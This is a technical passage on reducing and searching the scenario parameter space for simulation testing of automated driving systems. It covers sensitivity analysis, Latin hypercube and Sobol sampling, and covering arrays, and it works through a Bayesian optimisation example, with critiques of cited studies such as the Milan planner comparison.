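Sensitivity analysis estimates how much each parameter contributes to changes in the score. One-at-a-time screening is the version that needs the fewest simulation runs. The tester simulates a baseline, then reruns the simulation with one parameter changed at a time and the others kept at their baseline values, which takes at least $d+1$ runs for $d$ parameters.

Take a made-up danger score for a car in a side wind,

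$$f(s, y, w) = s + 3yw,$$

where each parameter runs from −1 to 1. Here $s$ is the rescaled speed, $y$ is the position in the lane from the left edge to the right, and $w$ is the gust, from a full gust to the left to a full gust to the right. A gust is dangerous when it pushes the car towards the edge it is already near. A run fails when $f$ exceeds 2.

| Run | $s$ | $y$ | $w$ | $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
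| Baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Higher speed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Car at the right edge | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Full gust to the right | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Based on these four runs, a tester would keep speed as a search variable and fix position and gust at zero. In the remaining space, $f$ never exceeds 1 and no point fails, although 4.6 per cent of points in the full space do. A baseline with a moderate gust would have revealed the effect of position, so the result depends on the choice of baseline, which the tester made without knowing it mattered. *Effects of Controller Heterogeneity on Autonomous Vehicle Traffic* (2020) calls the method common and efficient, but notes that it is widely criticised when used alone because it neglects joint effects. The study therefore pairs it with Sobol indices.

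Sobol indices divide up the variance of the score, meaning how widely it scatters when all parameters vary at random. Each parameter $x_i$ has two:

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid x_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}, \qquad S_{Ti} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f \mid \text{all parameters except } x_i)\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f)} .$$

The first-order index $S_i$ is the share of the variance that $x_i$ explains by itself. The total-order index $S_{Ti}$ also includes the share from every interaction involving $x_i$. In the example, the speed has a variance of 1/3 and the term $3yw$ has a variance of 1, so the total variance is 4/3.

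| Parameter | First-order index | Total-order index |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Position in lane | 0 | 0.75 |
| Gust | 0 | 0.75 |

The first-order indices have the same flaw as the screening, because a gust to the right helps as often as it harms when the car's position is random. Only a total-order index near zero justifies dropping a parameter. *A Sensitivity Analysis Approach for Evaluating a Radar Simulation for Virtual Testing* (2020) computes both indices for a simulated radar sensor.

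To estimate a total-order index, the tester simulates $N$ random points, then simulates each one again, changing only $x_i$ to a new random value. The index is half the average squared difference between the paired scores, divided by the variance of the scores. This is one-at-a-time screening from $N$ random baselines. Computing both indices for every parameter usually takes $N(d+2)$ runs, so six parameters and $N = 1{,}000$ need 8,000 runs, or 27 hours at 12 seconds each. This is not worthwhile for a scenario with a large failure share, since random testing would have found a failure within minutes.

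### Impossible and unrecorded combinations

Physical constraints remove points without any simulation. In the cut-in where the ego car drives at 20 to 36 m/s and the other car at 15 to 36 m/s, requiring the other car to be slower removes 38 per cent of the search space. This saving is small compared with how much each added parameter enlarges the space.

Constraints shrink the space far more for trajectories. A car that picks one of five accelerations every half second for ten seconds has 95 trillion possible trajectories. If it can move at most one level up or down at each step, about 912 million remain, a hundred thousand times fewer. Simulating them all would still take some 350 years. The rule also removes real emergencies, because a frightened driver does go from accelerating to full braking in less than half a second. Constraints should exclude what vehicles cannot do, but it is easy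 to exclude rare driver behavior by mistake.

Relying on recorded traffic can lead to the same error. de Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, found 2,992 cut-ins in highD, a set of drone recordings of more than 100,000 vehicles on German motorways. A combination of speed and gap that occurs in one cut-in in 100,000 has a 97 per cent chance of being absent from a sample of that size, so its absence does not show that it cannot happen.

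When parameters are correlated, a few new ones can also replace many. A recorded speed profile is a long list of numbers, but neighbouring numbers are nearly equal and most profiles look alike. Singular value decomposition finds a small set of basic shapes such that adding a weighted sum of them to the average profile approximates each recording. The weights become the new parameters. In *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric for Scenario-Based Assessment* (2022), four of them explain 90.4 per cent of the variance in recordings of a braking car ahead. This percentage measures how well the motion is reproduced overall, but brief, hard braking adds little to the variance of a long profile, so the approximation may still miss it.

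### Spreading the runs evenly

Random points bunch up in some places and leave others empty. A Latin hypercube sample with $N$ runs avoids this in each parameter separately. The tester cuts every parameter's range into $N$ equal slices, puts one run in each slice, and shuffles the order of the slices independently for each parameter. If a system fails whenever the gap is in the shortest tenth of its range, ten Latin hypercube runs are certain to find a failure, while ten random runs have a 65 per cent chance.

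This certainty disappears when a failure needs two conditions, because a Latin hypercube spreads each parameter's values but combines them at random. If two parameters must each lie in a particular tenth of their ranges, failures fill 1 per cent of the space. A Latin hypercube with 100 runs then has a 67 per cent chance of hitting that region, against 63 per cent for random runs. With three such conditions and 1,000 runs, the advantage is less than one percentage point.

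Sobol sequences, named after the same Ilya Sobol as the indices, also spread the combinations. Each sequence is a fixed list in which every new point falls into a gap left by the earlier ones. With two parameters, the first 16 points include one in every cell of a 4 by 4 grid and one in each of 16 thin strips along either axis. The tester can stop at any time or continue the list, whereas a Latin hypercube fixes the number of runs in advance.

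Even this spread thins out as parameters are added. Splitting each range in half gives four boxes for two parameters, 1,024 for ten and over a million for twenty. A thousand runs in twenty dimensions leave more than 99.9 per cent of these coarse boxes empty, however the runs are placed. Estimating a failure share also gets harder. The usual error bound for a Sobol sequence shrinks as $(\ln N)^d/N$, while the error of random sampling shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$. Ignoring constants, the Sobol bound is the smaller of the two beyond about 5,500 runs with two parameters, but only beyond about $10^{39}$ runs with ten. That bound is for the worst case. If only two of the ten parameters matter, the points are usually still well spread over those two, and the sequence works nearly as well as it would in two dimensions, even if the tester doesn't know which two they are.

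### Covering arrays

Software testers approach the problem with covering arrays. A covering array of strength $t$ is a list of runs in which every combination of values of any $t$ parameters occurs at least once. The following five runs cover all pairs of values of four two-valued parameters, while testing every combination would take 16 runs.

| Run | Weather | Light | Vehicle ahead | Road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
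| 1 | dry | day | car | straight |
| 2 | dry | night | lorry | bend |
| 3 | rain | day | lorry | bend |
| 4 | rain | night | car | bend |
| 5 | rain | night | lorry | straight |

Any two columns contain all four pairs of their values. NIST, the American standards institute, notes that five runs are the fewest possible here.

Ten parameters with five values each have $5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$ combinations. Any two parameters have 25 pairs of values, and each run covers only one of them, so covering all pairs takes at least 25 runs. *Covering and radius-covering arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2010) shows that 25 runs are enough for up to six parameters. Seven parameters need exactly 29, which *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues, 2019) lists among the known optimal sizes. Ten parameters need at least 29 runs too, because deleting three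 columns from an array for ten parameters leaves an array for seven. The exact minimum for ten is unknown, and the smallest such array in the 2010 tables has 36 runs.

| Combinations covered | Proven minimum | Smallest array known in 2010 | Time at 12 seconds a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 29 | 36 | 7 minutes |
| All triples | 145 | 185 | 37 minutes |
| All sets of four | 725 | 1,245 | 4 hours |
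| All sets of five | 3,625 | 8,169 | 27 hours |
| All sets of six | 16,875 | 44,368 | 6 days |
| All ten | 9,765,625 | 9,765,625 | 3.7 years |

Random testing on the same grid would need about 250 runs for a 95 per cent chance of covering all 1,125 pairs. Failure reports support using small strengths. *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (Hiess and Kampel, 2025) cites analyses in which combinations of at most four to six inputs caused most software failures. A driving system is partly software, but its failures also come from physics and neural networks, where the condition that causes a failure is seldom as clear-cut as a wrong menu setting.

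The guarantee covers only the listed values, not those between them. If the five values of each parameter are evenly spaced across its range, a failure region that depends on two parameters can fill almost 1/16 of the space while every run in the array passes. Raising the strength does not help, since even the full grid of 9,765,625 runs misses this region. Random sampling would find it in about 16 runs on average. Covering arrays suit parameters with a fixed list of values, such as vehicle or road type, but work poorly for continuous parameters such as gaps and speeds.

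Some combinations are impossible, such as snow at 30 °C. Deleting a run that contains one also deletes the 44 other pairs in that run, so the algorithm has to exclude impossible combinations while it builds the array. *ComOpT* (2021), a research tool, does this for Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. It found runs in which the car hit crossing pedestrians and others in which it could not complete a trivial right turn.

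### An industrial cut-in

The carmaker Opel tried several of these reductions together. In *Which Scenarios Need to be Tested to Ensure Automated Driving Safety*, Weber, Frerichs and Eberle start from a motorway cut-in with 22 parameters that might influence the result, and quote an estimate of about $8 \cdot 10^{23}$ cases for such a scenario. They concluded that experts could hardly predict the parameters' ranges and probabilities, so they obtained realistic ranges from a traffic simulation of 3.7 km of motorway at a junction near Frankfurt. They then cut the ranges into slices and applied functional decomposition, which splits the driving system into functions such as sensing and deciding and tests each one only against the parameters that affect it.

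Covering all sets of three parameters required 1.4 million runs for the whole system and 30,000 when its functions were tested separately, about 45 times fewer. For sets of ten, the number fell from $9 \cdot 10^{13}$ to $3 \cdot 10^{12}$, a factor of 30. At 12 seconds a run, testing the functions separately would take 100 hours for sets of three and more than a million years for sets of ten. Weber and colleagues call the remaining size challenging.

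Functional decomposition assumes that each failure belongs to one function, but slightly late detection and slightly gentle braking can each pass their own test and together cause a crash. Slicing parameter ranges can also miss hazards. Weber and colleagues divide ranges by probability and represent each slice by its median. With ten equally likely slices, 5 per cent of real cut-ins would be at shorter distances than any in the suite, and those are the cut-ins most likely to end in a collision.

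### Semi-concrete scenarios

A better way to handle continuous parameters is to let the array choose a range and draw a value at random within it. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes such a scheme, in which the draws often follow real-world distributions. *SOTIF-Compliant Scenario Generation Using Semi-Concrete Scenarios and Parameter Sampling* (Birkemeyer, Fuchs and colleagues, 2023) measures what the random values add. SOTIF refers to ISO 21448, the safety standard on hazards that arise even though nothing in the vehicle is broken.

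A semi-concrete scenario fixes the discrete parameters, such as the vehicle type, and leaves the continuous ones as ranges. Birkemeyer and colleagues object to fixed values because a speed that represents "fast" on a straight road does not represent it in a sharp bend. Their test subject was an adaptive cruise control, which matches the car's speed to the vehicle ahead. Two researchers modelled its scenarios with 31 parameters and three sub-ranges for each continuous one. They compared three ways of filling in the continuous values:

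- a fixed, expert-chosen value for each sub-range (the baseline);
- a random value from the whole range;
- a random value from each sub-range, with the array covering the sub-ranges.

To score the suites, they made 50 faulty versions of the cruise control by injecting random faults, then counted how many each suite exposed. They repeated the random draws ten times.

| Coverage | Method | Runs | Compared with the baseline |
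|---|---|---|---|
| Each value once | Fixed values | 7 | |
| | Whole range | 5 | better (p = 0.042) |
| | Sub-ranges | 7 | somewhat better (p < 0.069) |
| All pairs | Fixed values | 80 | |
| | Whole range | 30 | no difference (p = 1.0) |
| | Sub-ranges | 80 | better (p < 0.005) |

Two of the four comparisons are statistically significant at the 0.05 level. The most useful result for a tester with little computing time may be one of the other two, in which 30 runs with random values exposed about as many faults as 80 runs with fixed values. Birkemeyer and colleagues also redrew the values, up to 50 times, whenever no object came into the sensor's view within ten seconds. This helped the five-run suite (p = 0.03) but made little difference to the pairwise suites. The experiment covers only one driver-assistance function, and exposing an artificial fault somewhere in the space is easier than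 finding every failure region of a finished system.

### What a dropped parameter can hide

One objection to these reductions is that a parameter can look harmless and still be necessary for a failure. De Gelder and Op den Camp tested this on the three scenario types in UN Regulation 157, the international rule for automated lane keeping: a car cutting in, a car cutting out to reveal a slower one, and a car ahead braking. They selected 362 cut-ins, 819 cut-outs and 482 braking scenarios from the highD recordings. Because the recordings contained no near-collisions, they simulated each scenario at ten starting distances. They ran each simulation twice, once with the other cars' recorded motion and once with a simplified motion described by a few parameters. If the simplification is harmless, the same runs should fail both times.

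The regulation describes a braking car by its initial speed, final speed and mean deceleration. This description did poorly except where nearly every run failed anyway, mainly because it missed failures that the recorded motion caused. It missed them because mean deceleration doesn't show how braking varies over time. A car that slows from 30 to 20 m/s in five seconds has a mean deceleration of 2 m/s², whether it brakes evenly or at 6 m/s² for one second and 1 m/s² for the other four. Five parameters from singular value decomposition did best in every braking comparison.

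For cut-outs, the version with constant speeds and an instantaneous lane change missed nearly all the failures of two of the four driver models. For cut-ins, the errors from the instantaneous lane change were mostly false alarms, because it gave the ego vehicle less time to react. The best description varied with the driver model and the pass/fail criterion. Effective dimension therefore depends on the system and the score as well as the traffic, and a reduction that was sound for one software version needs checking for the next. The study used simple driver models, not commercial systems, but a more complex system has more ways to react to a detail that the tester left out.

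Variance-based indices reduce the risk of dropping a parameter that matters, but they do not eliminate it. Suppose that a score equals the rescaled speed $s$, from −1 to 1, plus 2 if the sun is low, the lorry ahead is pale and the road is wet all at once. Each condition covers a tenth of its parameter's range. A run fails when the score exceeds 2, so every failure needs all three conditions. The total-order index of road wetness is about 0.01, so a tester who fixes every parameter with an index below 0.05 would keep the road dry and remove every failure from the search. The estimate is also unreliable. Among 1,000 pairs of runs that differ only in wetness, fewer than two on average would differ in score, and there is about a one in six chance that none would.

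Testers who sample at random can draw the seemingly harmless parameter at random in each run instead of fixing it, because extra parameters do not raise the number of random runs needed. In this example the failure share is 0.05 per cent, and 6,000 runs, or 20 hours, give a 95 per cent chance of finding a failure that would never occur on a dry road. A search that learns from its results needs more runs when parameters are added, which is why some optimisers choose their variables as they go. No such precaution covers a condition that nobody listed as a parameter.

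## Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation chooses each run from the results of earlier ones, whereas grids, covering arrays and Latin hypercubes fix all their runs in advance. It uses a surrogate model, a fast statistical model that predicts the simulator's score for untested scenarios and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. An acquisition function combines the prediction and the uncertainty into a rating of how worthwhile each test would be. The program simulates the highest-rated scenario, adds the result to its data, refits the model and repeats until the simulation budget runs out.

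Fitting the model takes computing time too, so the method is worthwhile only when simulations are slow. Driving simulations usually are. According to *Probabilistic Metamodels for an Efficient Characterization of Complex Driving Scenarios* (2021), detailed models and perception software limit how many concrete scenarios a tester can examine, even in a simulator. The first model also needs data from some starting runs. Awasthi and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of two to five runs per parameter, and choose theirs by Latin hypercube sampling.

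### The Gaussian process

The most common surrogate is a Gaussian process. It treats the score at every point of the scenario space as a random quantity until a simulation reveals it, and assumes that the scores at any finite set of points follow a joint normal distribution. A formula called the kernel gives the covariance between the scores at two points. A standard choice is the squared exponential kernel,

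$$k(x,x') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{(x_i-x'_i)^2}{\ell_i^2}\right).$$

The signal variance $\sigma_f^2$ describes how widely the scores vary overall. The length-scale $\ell_i$ describes how far parameter $i$ has to move before the score becomes nearly unrelated to its original value. The correlation between two points is 0.61 when they are one length-scale apart, 0.14 at two length-scales and 0.01 at three.

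Each parameter has its own length-scale, which makes the model useful when the effective dimension is low. If the best-fitting length-scale for road friction is many times longer than the friction range, friction hardly changes the predictions, and the search concentrates on the other parameters. The fitted length-scales therefore provide a rough sensitivity analysis without extra runs. Their reliability depends on the runs used to fit them, and a parameter that matters only in a small region can look irrelevant until a run samples that region.

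After $n$ runs with scores $y$, shifted so that the expected score is zero, the prediction at an untested point $x$ is a normal distribution with mean and variance

$$\mu(x) = k_*^\top K^{-1} y, \qquad \sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_*^\top K^{-1} k_* .$$

Here $K$ is the $n \times n$ matrix of kernel values between the tested points, and $k_*$ lists the kernel values between $x$ and each of them. The mean is a weighted sum of the observed scores, in which nearby runs normally count most. The variance starts at $\sigma_f^2$ and shrinks as tested points come closer to $x$. Its formula does not contain $y$, so for given length-scales the variance depends only on where the runs were, not on their scores.

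### One step by hand

Suppose a tester varies only the gap in a cut-in, from 5 to 60 m, and scores each run as 3 minus the minimum time to collision (TTC) in seconds, so a crash scores 3. A run with a 20 m gap had a minimum TTC of 2 seconds and scored 1. A run with a 50 m gap had a minimum TTC of 4 seconds and scored −1. Let the signal variance be 1 and the length-scale 15 m.

The two tested gaps are 30 m apart, so their kernel value is $\exp(-30^2/(2\cdot 15^2)) = 0.135$. An untested gap of 10 m has a kernel value of 0.801 with the first run and 0.029 with the second. The prediction there is

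$$\mu(10) = \begin{pmatrix}0.801 & 0.029\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.135\\ 0.135 & 1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ -1\end{pmatrix} = 1.157\,(0.801-0.029) = 0.893,$$

and the variance formula gives $1 - 0.648 = 0.352$, a standard deviation of 0.59. The model thus predicts a TTC of about 2.1 seconds at 10 m, give or take 0.6.

Four acquisition functions are common. In their formulas, $y^+$ is the highest score so far, $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative distribution and density functions of the standard normal distribution, and $z = (\mu(x)-y^+)/\sigma(x)$.

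- Probability of improvement is the chance that a run at $x$ beats the best score so far, $\mathrm{PI}(x) = \Phi(z)$. Some versions require it to win by a margin $\xi$, which replaces $y^+$ with $y^+ + \xi$.
- Expected improvement also counts the size of the gain. It is the average of $\max(0, f(x)-y^+)$, which works out as $\mathrm{EI}(x) = (\mu(x)-y^+)\,\Phi(z) + \sigma(x)\,\varphi(z)$.
- The upper confidence bound adds a multiple of the uncertainty to the prediction, $\mathrm{UCB}(x) = \mu(x) + \kappa\,\sigma(x)$, where the tester sets $\kappa$.
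- Thompson sampling draws one complete function at random from the Gaussian process, as it stands after the latest run, and tests the point where that function is highest.

The table applies the first three to five candidate gaps, with $\kappa = 2$ and the winner of each in bold.

| Gap | Mean | Standard deviation | Probability of improvement | Expected improvement | Upper confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
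| 5 m | 0.69 | 0.79 | 35% | 0.184 | **2.27** |
| 10 m | 0.89 | 0.59 | 43% | **0.187** | 2.08 |
| 15 m | 1.02 | 0.32 | **52%** | 0.136 | 1.65 |
| 35 m | 0.00 | 0.59 | 5% | 0.011 | 1.19 |
| 60 m | −0.89 | 0.59 | 0.1% | 0.0001 | 0.29 |

Probability of improvement picks the gap nearest to the best run. With a finer list of candidates it would pick one even nearer, because a gap of 19 m has a 61 per cent chance of beating the 20 m run, although the predicted improvement is only 0.02 seconds. A margin $\xi$ of half a second prevents this here, cutting the probability for the 15 m gap to 6 per cent and leaving 10 m and 5 m almost tied at 15 per cent. The upper confidence bound picks the 5 m gap at the end of the range, where the model has the least information of the three short gaps. Thompson sampling chooses at random, testing each candidate with the model's probability that it is the most dangerous,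 so it tests the short gaps most often and occasionally tries others.

Suppose the tester follows expected improvement, runs the test at 10 m and gets a TTC of 1.2 seconds, which is a score of 1.8. Applying the same formulas to the three tested points raises the predicted score at 5 m from 0.69 to 1.86 and cuts its standard deviation from 0.79 to 0.20. The smaller standard deviation depends on the kernel's assumption that scores change gradually. If the driving system swerves instead of braking at gaps below 8 m, the true score at 5 m could lie far outside the predicted range, and the tester could not tell this from the three results.

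Length-scales have to come from the data as well. The usual method picks the values that make the observed scores most probable, by maximising the log marginal likelihood

$$\log p(y \mid X) = -\tfrac12\, y^\top K^{-1} y - \tfrac12 \log|K| - \tfrac{n}{2}\log 2\pi .$$

The first term rewards a good fit to the scores and the second penalises a model so flexible that it would fit anything. With the two original runs, a length-scale of 45 m makes the scores 29 times less probable than one of 15 m, because it implies that the two scores should be similar when they are in fact opposite. The scores are almost equally probable under 5 m and 15 m, with a ratio of 1.16. The choice makes a large difference at the untested midpoint of 35 m, where the standard deviation is 1.00 for a length-scale of 5 m, 0.59 for 15 m and 0.08 for 45 m. A search that settles on too long a length-scale early will underestimate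 the uncertainty in large untested areas.

### From a hidden pedestrian to an intersection

*A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) lists a 2018 study that used Bayesian optimisation to find the critical boundaries of an adaptive cruise control. Two further studies, from 2019, used Bayesian optimisation with expected improvement. *Generating Adversarial Self-Driving Scenarios in High-Fidelity Simulators*, by Abeysirigoonawardena, Shkurti and Dudek, dealt with an unprotected turn, in which the car has no green arrow and must yield to others. The other dealt with a pedestrian who steps out from behind parked cars. Zhong and colleagues class the turn study as a search for one failure and the pedestrian study as a search for several different ones.

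In the pedestrian study, *Identification of Test Cases for Automated Driving Systems Using Bayesian Optimization*, Gangopadhyay, Khastgir and colleagues varied the car's speed (40 to 60 km/h), the pedestrian's speed (5 to 20 km/h), the crossing angle (0 to 10 degrees) and the car's deceleration after the stop command (3 to 6 m/s²). The score was the distance between car and pedestrian. One collision occurred with the car travelling at 58 km/h and decelerating at 3 m/s², and the pedestrian running at 17.8 km/h.

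Expected improvement looks for a single worst point, so Gangopadhyay and colleagues added a step. After finding a minimum, their program moves outwards along each parameter until the score is safe again, removes the resulting box from the space and searches what is left. Its widths are measured through one point, so a diagonal failure region will extend beyond the box, and the program will report the remainder as a new region.

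They saw no violations above a deceleration of 5 m/s² and concluded that braking harder than this is a safe strategy. This is doubtful, because the car's radar reached 15 m and a car at 60 km/h needs 23 m to stop even at 6 m/s². If the pedestrian survived those runs, it was presumably because the slower car and the pedestrian reached the crossing point at different times. The four parameters did not include when the pedestrian set off.

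Schütt, Heinrich and colleagues compared criticality metrics as search targets in *An Application of Scenario Exploration to Find New Scenarios* (2022). They mention six metrics in the abstract but use five in the experiments: straight-line distance, distance along the vehicles' paths, gap time (the predicted interval between two road users at the crossing point), post-encroachment time, and worst-time-to-collision, a version of TTC that also works outside car-following. The ego vehicle turned at an intersection with a pedestrian, a truck and another car. The program varied the pedestrian's delay, the ego vehicle's starting position and the other car's top speed.

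All five metrics led to similar critical areas, although their values are not comparable. In the right-turn scenario, the danger arose when the ego vehicle arrived just behind the truck, which hid the pedestrian. The other car's speed made almost no difference, perhaps because it started too close to the intersection to have time to accelerate. When Schütt and colleagues replaced the pedestrian's delay with the other car's starting position, that car's speed did affect parts of the left-turn scenario. A parameter with no influence in one logical scenario can therefore have an effect after another parameter is changed.

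The full grid had 625,000 points and would have taken 217 days, while the search used about 430 runs and took under four hours. The saving is this large partly because the grid was so fine, with steps of 0.2 m and 0.14 seconds and 50 values for a speed that turned out not to matter. A grid that left out that speed and used steps of 1 m and half a second for the other two parameters would have needed 765 runs. Nobody ran the full grid, so it is not known what the search missed.

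A search that concentrates on dangerous scenarios also produces many nearly identical cases. In *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, a follow-up with about 400 simulated runs, Schütt, Otten and Sax (2023) grouped the runs by the ego vehicle's motion or by how the danger developed over time, so that a few runs could represent each group. They compared whole runs because they considered a point's position in the parameter space a poor predictor of its outcome.

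Bayesian optimisation is now routine enough to serve as a component in other work. *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model* (2026) ran a separate optimisation for each of 100 simulated pedestrians who differed in perception, thinking and movement. Each search looked for the time to arrival, between 6 and 18 seconds, that minimised the post-encroachment time, and runs with a post-encroachment time below 1.5 seconds became test cases. A single parameter hardly needs Bayesian optimisation, since a grid with steps of 0.1 seconds has only 121 points, though 100 pedestrians would bring the total to 12,100.

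### Other surrogates

The computing time for a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of runs, because of the matrix $K$. Wu and colleagues describe Gaussian processes as ineffective beyond about ten parameters and several thousand runs. The squared exponential kernel also assumes that scores vary smoothly, but driving scores can change abruptly.

Gradient-boosted trees handle cliffs better than smooth models do. A decision tree splits the space with questions such as "is the gap below 12 m?" and predicts one constant for each resulting box. Boosting adds many small trees, each fitted to the errors that the previous ones left. The sum can jump from safe to dangerous at a threshold, which a smooth model would blur. Sun and colleagues compared six surrogates on two logical scenarios, and Wu and colleagues report that XGBoost, a widely used implementation of boosted trees, performed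 best. Two scenarios are a narrow basis for a general ranking, but the result suggests that the Gaussian process is popular partly out of habit.

Trees give a prediction without an uncertainty, so the acquisition function needs another basis for exploration. *An adaptive multi-fidelity sampling framework for safety analysis* (2022) lists the usual substitutes in a table of earlier methods. One works with Gaussian processes, nearest neighbours or XGBoost, and favours points with poor predicted performance that lie far from all earlier samples. Another predicts from the nearest tested points and favours places where their results differ, to find the boundary between passing and failing rather than the worst case.

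Bayesian optimisation can also model a pass or fail result instead of a score. *Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2019) used Gaussian process classification, which predicts the probability of a pass, to locate the boundary between passing and failing for a car approaching a traffic jam. Feng, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, combined regression with classification for a cut-in and designed their own acquisition function. Their search starts from a general model of driving and uses test results to correct it for the particular vehicle, because scenarios that challenge the general model may not challenge that vehicle.

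### The Milan planner study

The study by Awasthi and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano is unusual because a full grid of tests provides the correct answer. It tests a motion planner based on model predictive control, which repeatedly solves an optimisation problem over the next stretch of road and carries out the first part of the solution. The planner follows, stops or overtakes, and changes its priorities accordingly. Keeping clear of the car ahead is a hard constraint, so the planner never collides in these tests. It fails by leaving the road or by finding no valid plan at the start.

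These two failure types need two scores. The first is the largest sideways displacement during the run, with failure above 3.5 m, the width of a lane. The second is the solver status, which records only whether the optimisation program found a plan. When it finds none, the car never moves and its sideways displacement stays at the starting value of 1.75 m, so the displacement score does not distinguish this failure from an uneventful drive.

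For three parameters, Awasthi and colleagues combined each score with Thompson sampling and with probability of improvement, and repeated each combination ten times from different starting samples. Each search began with 15 runs and stopped once it had found both failure types, or after 150 runs.

| Score | Acquisition function | Searches that missed a failure type |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways displacement | Thompson sampling | 0 of 10 |
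| Sideways displacement | Probability of improvement | 5 of 10 |
| Solver status | Thompson sampling | 0 of 10 |
| Solver status | Probability of improvement | 2 of 10 |

The worked example above explains the five misses. Once probability of improvement has found a run that leaves the road, it keeps testing nearby, and the displacement score does not steer it towards the cases without a plan. The solver status is flat until the first failure, so searches guided by it explored the space more or less blindly until they found one. Thompson sampling with the displacement score was the only combination without outliers, and Awasthi and colleagues went on to use it with six parameters.

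Bayesian optimisation quickly found runs that left the road but had trouble finding cases where the solver returned no plan. One search needed 472 runs. Awasthi and colleagues then alternated between the two scores, fitting the surrogate to displacement in one iteration and to solver status in the next. This reduced the mean, median and spread of the number of runs needed to find the cases without a plan. Alternating makes sense when the failure types can be listed beforehand, but it does not help find failures that none of the scores detects.

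### How much did the search save?

Awasthi and colleagues report that their search needs one to two orders of magnitude fewer runs than the full grid, but the comparison favours the search in two ways. The grid runs every point, including the thousand or more that come after both failure types have been found, while the search stops once it has found one of each. The search was also capped at 150 runs against the grid's 1,331, so any successful search would use at most about a ninth as many.

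Random testing with the same stopping rule is a fairer opponent, and the sizes of the clusters are enough to work out how it would do. Let $p_a$ and $p_b$ be the shares of the two failure types. The wait for both equals the wait for one plus the wait for the other, minus the wait for whichever comes first. The average number of random runs is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[N] = \frac{1}{p_a} + \frac{1}{p_b} - \frac{1}{p_a+p_b}.$$

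With three parameters, 56 of the 1,331 grid points left the road and 52 had no plan, which gives $23.8 + 25.6 - 12.3 = 37$ runs. With six parameters, 6,174 of the 19,800 points left the road and 720 had no plan, which gives $3.2 + 27.5 - 2.9 = 28$ runs.

| | Three parameters | Six parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Full grid | 1,331 | 19,800 |
| Random draws from the grid, average | 37 | 28 |
| Random draws from the grid, median | 30 | 19 |
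| Random draws for a 95% chance of both types | 90 | 81 |

With three parameters, Awasthi and colleagues report that the Bayesian search needed a mean and median of under 100 runs, including the starting runs. They call its efficiency with six parameters comparable. This is not evidence of an advantage over random draws, which also need fewer than 100 runs. By the study's own measure, random testing would be 36 times as efficient as the grid with three parameters and about 700 times as efficient with six, so the orders-of-magnitude difference reflects the grid's inefficiency.

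A weakness of the calculation is that it assumes draws from the grid points, many of which lie on the edges of the box. The failures without a plan lie in a corner, where a fast car starts close behind a slow one, so they take up a smaller share of the volume than of the grid. For a small corner cluster on the coarse six-parameter grid, the share of the volume could be less than half the share of the grid. If it were half, the average for random search would rise to about 59 runs with three parameters and 55 with six, which is still within the range reported for the Bayesian search.

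Random draws would also have been more dependable than probability of improvement. They would miss one of the failure types within 150 runs in about 0.4 per cent of attempts, whereas 7 of the 20 searches in the table of misses did so. Chance is an even less likely explanation for the search that took 472 runs. Even if the cases without a plan filled only half their grid share, random testing would take that long about once in 5,700 attempts. The displacement score must have kept the search away from those cases, because the runs there looked harmless.

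The planner was a poor subject for Bayesian optimisation, because its failures fill 8 to 35 per cent of the grid and the main score could not detect one type. The method has more to offer when failures are rare and the score slopes towards them. If the system in the cut-in example failed only in the shortest thousandth of the gap range, random testing would need 1,000 runs on average. Bayesian optimisation with the upper confidence bound would test the 5 m gap on the third run and find the failure. However, a tester with 100 machines can start 100 random runs at once, while the basic Bayesian method waits for each result before it chooses the next run. Thompson sampling reduces the waiting, because the program can draw several functions from the same model and test the highest point of each in parallel.

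## Search with many parameters and several failure regions

The Bayesian searches described so far varied one to six parameters and used a few hundred runs. Opel's motorway cut-in had 22 parameters, and mapping the failures of a driving system that can fail in several unrelated ways may take thousands of runs. Standard Bayesian optimisation works poorly with that many parameters or runs. Its usual acquisition functions are also designed to find a single highest point, while a tester wants every region above the threshold.

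### Where the standard method weakens

A Gaussian process's computing time grows with the cube of the number of runs, so long searches become slow. In Wu and colleagues' comparison of search algorithms, standard Bayesian optimisation took more than a minute to propose its next batch of tests once it had 2,000 results. By the cubic rule, it would take about eight minutes at 4,000 results and eight and a half hours at 16,000. Approximate calculations on a graphics processor greatly reduce this time. In *Scalable Global Optimization via Local Bayesian Optimization*, Eriksson, Pearce and colleagues (2019) used them to run a standard Gaussian process through 20,000 tests of a 60-parameter problem with three hours of computing.

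Adding parameters also moves scenarios farther apart, which faster computing does not fix. If every parameter is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the squared difference between two random values averages 1/6, so two random scenarios with $d$ parameters lie about $\sqrt{d/6}$ apart. With a length-scale of 0.5 for every parameter, the squared exponential kernel gives two such scenarios a correlation of about $e^{-d/3}$, which is 0.51 for two parameters, 0.14 for six and 0.0003 for 24. Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024), in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, spread 5,000 points evenly over a 24-parameter space and found that the points were practically independent under such a model. Away from the tested points, the model predicts the same average score and the same large uncertainty everywhere.

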